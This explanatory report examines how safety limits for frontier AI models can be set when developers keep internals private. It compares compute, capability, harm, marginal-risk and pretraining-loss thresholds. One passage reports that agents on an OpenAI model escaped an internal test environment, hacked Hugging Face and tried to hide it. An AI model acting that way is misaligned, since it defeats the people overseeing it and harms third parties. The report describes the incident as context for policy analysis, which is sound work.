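# Setting acceptable safety limits for AI systems whose internal workings are not public

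## What a safety limit is and what outsiders cannot see

A safety limit for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a stated level of risk or ability beyond which someone must change, restrict or stop the system. Engineers have long used such limits for boilers, aircraft and power stations. Limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are recent, and the companies that build the models write most of them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most international standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and deal with systems built for a narrow task.

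Anyone outside these companies who has to set or accept a limit faces two difficulties. People in the field still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. Outsiders also cannot see most of a system's internals: the model's weights and computations, the developer's training and test records, and the developer's private uses of the model and decisions about it.

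### Risk, residual risk and a gas boiler

The vocabulary of safety limits comes from older industries. *Safety aspects* (2014) is a guide for people who draft safety standards, issued by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the damage. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

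Under these definitions, "safe" means free of intolerable risk, so something safe can still carry some risk. Tolerable risk is the level society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. ISO/IEC advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because readers take "safety" as a guarantee. A safety limit therefore always includes both a measurement and a judgement about what risk people will accept.

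Domestic gas boilers are an example of how a safety limit is set. A badly burning boiler produces carbon monoxide, which can kill. Cheyney and Cotton (2002) worked out a limit in *Combustion Performance Safety Action Levels for Domestic Gas Appliances*, written for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national safety regulator, and the energy company Centrica. They started from the World Health Organization's guideline for the air people breathe, which is an average of 10 parts per million of carbon monoxide over eight hours. Outdoor air already contains about 1 part per million, which leaves 9 for the boiler to add.

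An engineer on a service visit can't sit in the room for eight hours, but can put a probe in the flue and read the ratio of carbon monoxide to carbon dioxide. Cheyney and Cotton therefore converted the room limit into a flue limit:

ratio = (9 × n × V × 39) ÷ (3,600,000 × F × H × S/100)

Here n is the number of times the room's air changes in an hour, V the room's volume in cubic metres, H the boiler's heat input in kilowatts, S the percentage of flue gas that spills into the room, and F a correction for gas collecting at different heights. The 9 is the permitted rise in carbon monoxide, in parts per million, and the other numbers are fixed conversion factors. For example, a 20 kW boiler in a room of 20 cubic metres, with one air change an hour, 1% spillage and no height correction, gives a ratio of just under 0.01. Doubling the spillage halves the permitted ratio, and Cheyney and Cotton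 thought their spillage figures were the assumption most open to dispute. They settled on 0.008, a value already in use for boilers, and checked it against a 1991 national survey of appliances. The appliances could meet it, apart from some open-flue gas fires.

Readings from real boilers can be far below the limit. A July 2026 inspection record from the University of Warwick shows readings of 0.0001 at the boiler's low setting and 0.0007 at its high setting. For another model, Worcester Bosch sets installers a target of under 0.004 in its *Bosch Worcester 2000 Series* manual. The safety margin is the gap between the limit and the measured value. It allows for error and for wear before the next visit, which HSE's *Gas safety* page advises at least every 12 months.

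Some risk survives all this. According to the Cross Government Group on Gas Safety and Carbon Monoxide (CO) Awareness' *Cross Government Report on Gas Safety and Carbon Monoxide (CO) Awareness*, more than 23 million British and Northern Irish households are on the gas grid, and HSE received reports of 20 deaths from gas incidents in Great Britain in the five years to 2024/25. That is about four a year, or very roughly one for every six million connected homes. (The count depends on what goes into it: accidental carbon monoxide poisoning of every kind kills around 25 people a year in England and Wales.)

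The boiler limit is no more certain than its assumptions, but outsiders can check it. Cheyney and Cotton printed every assumption, so a critic can dispute the 1% and redo the calculation, and any qualified engineer can open the boiler and take the reading.

### Three layers of internals

With an AI system, "the internals" can mean several things, and a limit may need any of them.

The model itself is one thing outsiders may be unable to inspect. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has adjusted. Its computations are the arithmetic it performs with those numbers on each input. Many recent models also produce reasoning traces, which are working text that comes before the answer. A developer can keep all of this private, or let users see only the answers and perhaps a summary of the traces.

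Outsiders also cannot see the developer's training and test records, which show what data went in, which tests the staff ran, how hard they tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and which results were unfavourable. A published score means little without these records. Ziosi and colleagues note that a test can understate a model's abilities if testers allow it less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. They also find that developers' public accounts of safety tests lack detail.

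The outermost layer concerns the company's conduct more than its technology. It covers what the developer does with the model in-house, who decides to release it and on what grounds. This layer matters because a limit that applied only to products on sale would not have covered an incident in the summer of 2026. Rough reports that during an internal evaluation, agents running on an OpenAI model broke out of their test environment and got online, where they hacked Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they had done.

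### Withheld, shared with a few, or not understood

In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems are a "black box", meaning that it is not clear why they produce the results they do. The phrase is apt, but it blurs the distinction between facts about a model that are secret and facts that nobody knows, including the developer. This distinction is important for setting safety limits.

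Developers usually keep test results and release decisions secret. Publishing them would immediately inform the public, though it may compromise security or reveal commercial secrets.

Developers sometimes show non-public evidence to a few outsiders, as Anthropic did with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The material Anthropic shared included an internal review of the argument, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic held a general right to veto publication. Anthropic cut nothing from the review, but unless the underlying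 material is published, readers have to trust METR on evidence they cannot check.

The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company based its case mainly on the survey, which had 16 respondents. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so METR wrote that, judging by the answers to that question alone, the risk could lie anywhere between 0% and 50%. Five respondents had at first given a higher answer. After Anthropic followed up, four lowered their answers and one never answered the question directly.

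METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but it judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate for that conclusion. It relied largely on its own evaluations and on months of public use of the model without credible reports of such automation.

Anthropic did not have the missing probability either. A better survey would narrow the range, and METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%". But based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately, and more openness about the survey would not improve their judgment.

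Disclosure can give the public, and auditors or governments without privileged access, information that others already have, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Model weights are the clearest example. Some developers publish them for anyone to download, yet people who have the weights still don't know what the model will do in every situation, or why. Publishing them lets more researchers study these questions, which has some value, but the answers have to come from research.

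Ziosi and colleagues classify the independence of outside assessors as an implementation failure in AI risk management, one that could be fixed with money, law and will. They list other unsolved problems under a lack of scientific consensus: whether ability tests stay valid as models improve, whether those tests predict real-world harm, and how well safeguards work.

### From a named harm to a rule

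To set a limit, a standards body must choose what to measure, choose a level, link that level to evidence someone could collect, obtain the evidence, win agreement, and write and later revise the rule. For the boiler, the measure was carbon monoxide and the level was 10 parts per million. The formula linked that level to evidence, the probe in the flue supplied the evidence, consultation won agreement, and a code of practice set out the rule.

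The order is flexible. If nobody can obtain the evidence, the body has to go back and choose another measure. It also has to seek agreement before the experts have finished. Sir Frank Layfield, who held the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, wrote in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked. HSE published guidelines on tolerable risk in response.

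Suppose a committee wants to limit an AI model's risk of a named harm, such as a death from a hospital cyberattack that the model made possible, to no more than one chance in a million per year. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* treats an individual's risk of death as broadly acceptable below one in a million per year, and aviation and nuclear regulators use figures of the same type. HSE adds that its figures are guidelines to be used with common sense.

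The committee first has to say whether its limit applies to each person's risk or to the risk of any death in the country. If each person in a country of 70 million may run a one-in-a-million risk of death a year, the limit permits about 70 deaths a year. If one in a million is instead the chance of even one such death anywhere in the country, the limit is some 70 million times stricter. To settle whose risk counts, HSE defines a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a child who is always in the house nearest to a nuclear plant. It is hard to say who the equivalent person would be for a language model.

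The committee's other needs follow from the definition of risk and from the list of what ISO/IEC tell drafters to assemble. That list includes working knowledge of the product, its incident history, its protective measures and its likely future development.

| What the committee must know | Gas boiler | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed, and how often | Households on the grid, with known patterns of use | Developers hold the usage data; Ziosi and colleagues find that they disclose little of it |
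| How many people will attempt the harm | Does not arise; the harm is accidental | Partly in developers' misuse records, partly unknown to anyone |
| How often an attempt or fault does harm, and how much | Years of incident reports and well-known effects of the gas | Few precedents, and tests that predict real harm poorly |
| How far the safeguards reduce the risk | Flues, ventilation, alarms and servicing have a long record | Many safeguards are new, with little record in real use |
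| Where the product runs and how it will change | In a fixed place, with wear between yearly visits | In-house uses are private; new tools can add abilities after testing |
| Which reading shows a breach | A flue ratio above 0.008 | No agreed reading |

More openness would fill the usage row and much of the row on where the model runs, and it would help with the safeguards. It would help least with the rate of harm and the choice of a reading, and the committee needs both to tell whether a given model meets the limit.

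It also cannot wait and count incidents. With 23 million households on the grid, a yearly rate of one in a million per household would produce about 23 cases a year, but a new AI model has no such history. ISO/IEC warn that an absence of past incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk, and HSE likewise does not accept a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

When likelihood is very uncertain, HSE's assessors assume that the event will happen and consider only its consequences. A committee that did the same for AI would ask whether a model can contribute to a death, rather than how often it will. Developers already do something close to this when they set capability thresholds, which are limits defined by what a model can do, instead of risk thresholds, which are defined by the likelihood and severity of harm.

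## Choosing what the limit measures

A committee that wants to limit deaths from hospital cyberattacks can state its limit in at least three ways. It could name an amount of harm, such as one expected death a year. It could name a capability, such as breaking into a well-defended hospital network without human help. Or it could set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and require extra checks on every model above it.

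*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes compute as a very rough proxy for risk and capability as a better one. The public cares about harm, but compute is much easier to measure. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and it is easier to measure than harm but harder to measure than compute.

### Compute, capability and harm

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins. Outsiders depend on them to report it, but an auditor who knew which chips a developer had used, and for how long, could check it.

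With a compute limit, regulators will examine some large models that are harmless and miss some small ones that are dangerous. The limit also goes out of date as training methods improve. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example in which developers triple their compute and also triple the efficiency of their algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall. A regulator counting operations would see only a threefold gain. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with a twenty-seventh of the compute, about 4 × 10²³ operations, well below the EU's limit.

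In a policy proposal of June 2026, Anthropic still used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, along with a test of the developer's revenue or research spending. It accepted that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case a capability threshold may make sense. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look. Another proposed stand-in is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage.

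A model's capability is a more direct measure of danger than the compute used to train it. A model with no skill at breaking into networks is of little use to someone planning a cyberattack on a hospital, however much compute went into it. Anyone with access to the model can test for this skill by giving it the task, although a failure may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough.

A capability test doesn't measure conditions outside the model, such as how many attackers there are or how well hospitals are defended. Two models with the same skills can pose very different risks if anyone can download one and only vetted security firms can use the other.

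A limit on harm covers all of this, and older industries use such limits routinely. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. But the committee would first have to decide which harms count, and that decision affects how strict the limit should be. US regulators used to set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which allows about the same total. By the same logic, a limit on hospital deaths alone should be stricter than a limit on all deaths from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

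The committee would also have to choose the period and area that the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month window would suit companies' yearly planning but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. US nuclear regulators consider individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. A fixed radius would not work for an AI model, because people can use it to attack a hospital anywhere. Finally, the committee needs to decide which harms to attribute to the model. It might count deaths from an attack that the model helped with, but leave out indirect effects such as harm to workers whose jobs the model replaces.

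A limit on harm is harder to check than to state. According to Koessler and colleagues, developers have only part of the necessary information. Governments have the intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable, so the committee would lack some of the information it needs for an estimate even if developers published everything they know.

### Letting risk inform capability thresholds

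Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm society wants to avoid. They also give different dangers a common unit. Without one, a company might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster from biological weapons and a one-in-a-hundred chance from cyberattacks without noticing the difference. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this. Unlike an estimate, though, a threshold commits the company to act.

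It helps to set the numerical limit before a model is built. Once the model exists, the company has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable, whatever that risk turns out to be, and a limit set beforehand makes this harder. Because the limit measures harm, developers can meet it in any way that works, and regulators don't have to write today's safeguards into law. However, regulators have to check each developer's estimate and may have to produce their own.

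The main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are poor. Assessors have few past incidents to count, so they rely on modelling and expert opinion, and risk estimation in general works badly for rare, very large events. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that no single assessor controls the total estimate. For a biological weapon, one assessor would estimate how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the agent, and others would take the later steps up to its release.

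Two other objections worry them less. The first is that AI models, like electricity, have more uses than any developer can foresee. They reply that regulators can specify which effects count, much as courts limit what a person is liable for. The second is that people disagree about how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. But companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

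They recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets the risk threshold, which is the highest acceptable level of harm. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to the harm. The capability at which the estimated harm would exceed the limit becomes the capability threshold, and staff test for that capability. The estimate informs the choice of capability threshold but does not settle it, because experts may have good reason to distrust the estimate, or the capability may bring large benefits. Companies can also check a release against the risk threshold directly. If the estimated harm exceeds it, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

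Developers already do part of this. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers typically start from the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They also consider what skills and tools an attack would require, and how capable different attackers are, from novices to advanced hacking groups. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues complained that companies mostly did not consider likelihood.

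Their recommendation depends on two claims: that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and that capability test results are much less uncertain. The first claim is still true. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate the companies' cyber thresholds into expected harm, but they describe all their parameter values as illustrative. Even their estimate of what cybercrime would cost worldwide without AI, about $500 billion a year, has a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

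Later experience supports the second claim less than the first. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy's web page that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. OpenAI had a similar difficulty that August with a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI needed over three more weeks of gathering evidence to conclude that Astra had reached it.

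The recommendation still stands, because testers can at least run and repeat a capability test, which nobody can do with a catastrophe. But capability tests are no longer clearly the better choice, as they were in 2024. The companies have also largely skipped the first step of stating how much harm is acceptable. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds contain a probability or a figure for harm, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) does define a catastrophe in figures, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But it doesn't say what probability of catastrophe is too high.

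### Three companies and one risk

Anterola and colleagues set the three companies' cyber wording side by side. OpenAI's dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. The Anthropic row in the summary below reflects the policy version that took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Company and level | What crosses the line | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically | Not stated |
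| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its voluntary policy | Does not arise |

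A model that can break into an ordinary company's network from start to finish meets OpenAI's definition of High as soon as a test shows that it can. Google DeepMind's wording also requires someone to judge how much extra harm would follow. If few attackers could use the model, or if breaches of such networks seldom do severe damage, it may fall below that threshold. Anterola and colleagues likewise conclude that a model can reach OpenAI's High without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no cyber threshold.

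Conversely, a model that only gave expert advice on one difficult step of an attack on a power grid would automate very little of the attack but might add severe expected harm.

These differences also affect who can check the limit. An outside tester with enough access and a realistic practice network could look for the abilities OpenAI lists, but would have to decide what "reasonably hardened" means. To check Google DeepMind's threshold, the tester would also need a risk model and data on attackers. Copying OpenAI's wording would therefore give a standards body a limit that is easier to test, though Google DeepMind's is closer to the harm.

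Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) had already reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains both cyber thresholds. The new rules may well be stricter, but the rewrite began just as a model was approaching the Critical threshold, when it matters most that a company has set its limit in advance.

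Anthropic never settled on a cyber threshold. Its May 2025 policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but said the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The rewritten policy of 24 February 2026 omitted the category, and none of the four amendments between then and July restored it. The policy now has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that might sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research.

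However, Anthropic also has a compliance framework that covers cyberattacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates it to 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces the risk of cyber offence, and it sorts models' capabilities into tiers. Anterola and colleagues are therefore right that Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but their statement is too broad for the company as a whole.

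The two documents also define catastrophe differently. In Anthropic's voluntary policy, it means something like a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would easily meet the Californian definition but probably not Anthropic's.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure where AI worsens an existing danger rather than creating a new one. For example, hospitals suffered cyberattacks long before language models existed, so a new model is not responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be measured as an absolute amount, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

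The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline varies by purpose. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, it suggests a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If it judges that AI risk across the industry is high, it may still justify going ahead by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That baseline rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous system. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI also considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses marginal risk.

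Suppose that, without AI, cyberattacks on hospitals would cause 10 deaths a year in some country. Three companies each release two models a year. The regulator approves any model expected to add no more than 1 death a year to those that rivals' models already make possible, and each new model is expected to add 0.9.

| Release | Added to rivals' models | Added to a world without AI | Expected deaths a year |
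|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| 5th | 0.9 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 6th | 0.9 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| 12th | 0.9 | 10.8 | 20.8 |

All twelve models pass, and after two years the expected number of deaths has more than doubled. If the regulator had instead allowed at most 5 extra deaths a year compared with a world without AI, it would have refused the sixth model.

Still, there is a serious case for looking at marginal risk. Suppose one company had voluntarily held back the sixth model, and a rival had released an equally capable one a month later. The country would have avoided 0.075 deaths, which is one month's share of 0.9 deaths a year. The first company would have lost customers, and its users would have lost any benefits of the model, such as helping hospitals find their own security flaws.

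Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 but did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

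But every company can argue this way. Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. In the example, if each company also counted its rivals' next models as part of the baseline, it could estimate its own added risk at about zero, and no release would ever exceed the limit.

Measuring marginal risk also requires more information about internals. To work out what its model adds, a company must know what its rivals' models can do and how well their safeguards work, and rivals keep much of this private. Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models in some circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one as capable. It accepts that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether those circumstances apply. An outside body would need evidence from several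 companies to check a marginal-risk claim, but from only one to check a limit on a single model's capability.

Anthropic has set conditions on its use of the marginal-risk argument. Its risk reports must cover the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if Anthropic's share is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. These conditions make it easier to see when the company is relying on the argument, but they don't limit the total risk.

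The case for marginal risk is strongest when one developer acts alone and its rivals carry on, but a standards body can set a rule for all of them. A rule that binds all three companies in the example would also stop the rival's version of the sixth model, and expected deaths would stay at 14.5 a year. For such a rule, a fixed baseline like Anthropic's world of 2023 makes more sense than a comparison with rivals. The marginal argument still applies to developers the rule can't reach, such as companies abroad or groups that build on models people have already downloaded. The committee would have to estimate how soon one of them would release an equally dangerous model anyway.

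## An example of a proposed measure: pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. This is one result of training, whereas compute measures how much work went into it. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss to set limits that all frontier developers would share, and published its own record to start the discussion.

### How to calculate loss and perplexity

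Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. During reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, such as writing code or solving science problems, and rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning.

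A developer measures pretraining loss on held-out text, which is text kept out of the training data. For each word, the developer looks up the probability p that the model gave it based on the words before it. If the text is "The nurse checked the patient's pulse twice", for example, the developer looks up the probability of "the" after "The nurse checked", then of "patient's" after "The nurse checked the", and so on. The loss for each word is −ln(p), the negative natural logarithm of its probability.

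| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| patient's | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| pulse | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| twice | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The four losses add up to 4.61, so the average is 1.15. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the average loss, which is about 3.2 here. The model did about as well as one that always had to guess among three equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

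Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, people also call it log-perplexity. A lower loss means better prediction, so a safety limit on loss is a floor that developers may not go below.

### OpenAI's proposals

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives figures for how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

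*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that pretraining loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. If OpenAI calculates loss with natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1.

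Loss has several advantages as a measure. It is a single number that tracks a broad range of abilities, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which leaves time to prepare. It also reflects better training methods, which a count of operations doesn't capture. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They therefore fall below the threshold in California's SB 53 and in New York's equivalent law.

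Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's reasoning traces. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the main paragraph, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them.

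Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader appeal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

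Neither post names a first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses their post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a condition for going further is more than most developers have offered each other, but no lab can break the rule until someone picks a number.

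### The sudden fall in 2026

The choice of number may be urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the later decline at four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend.

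At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and reach 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, it would take roughly a year and a half to reach 0.70 and more than two years to reach 0.68. A standards body would therefore have either less than three months or well over a year to set its first limit before OpenAI enters Pachocki's window, depending on which rate continues.

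The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the fall was catching up, and the pace should ease. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's loss kept falling in the meantime, and its fall also seems to have sped up in 2026, but less clearly.

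Some of the curve's shape could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions that the held-out set is small and that GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, which OpenAI may not have corrected for. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggested that newer models may do well on code simply because developers now train them on more of it.

Measures of ability did not jump along with loss, which matters more for a safety limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. Neither this index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

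As an explanation, three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as reasoning traces, and that progress there can raise test scores while loss barely changes. Techkoll points out that this is only a hypothesis, published in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Whatever the cause, a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

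### What loss misses

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most basic is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with groups of models that have nearly the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 reports these figures:

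| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A second Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), lists the same scores for the four OpenAI models, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists the same scores for GPT-4o and o3. With a floor of 0.89, regulators would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

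Outsiders can't recompute the scores because Anthropic's index relies mostly on the company's own unpublished tests. According to *Epoch AI*, a web summary of how the index works, the scores also aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Still, few people would dispute that o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, were far more capable than GPT-4o.

These examples show that the gap can be large, but they come from a period when reinforcement learning was advancing unusually fast. Ivanov estimated the gap's usual size in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measuring the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using this loss and the reasoning model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in Epoch scores.

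With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap left developers able to improve only reinforcement learning and the computing time a model uses for each answer. They would then work harder on both, and the slowdown would be smaller.

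As Ivanov points out, a halving could still be useful. It would give a standards body more time, but the models would keep getting more capable without ever breaching the limit.

### Gaming the number and shifting the risk

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on some goal other than predicting the next word. Neither change would necessarily make the finished model less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Because it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite, no matter how capable it is otherwise.

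Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by gaming it this way. To lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but concedes that a developer could do it trivially by sabotaging predictions on a particular dataset. Kaplan's argument is stronger, because developers have had little reason to distort their loss so far and a cap would give them one.

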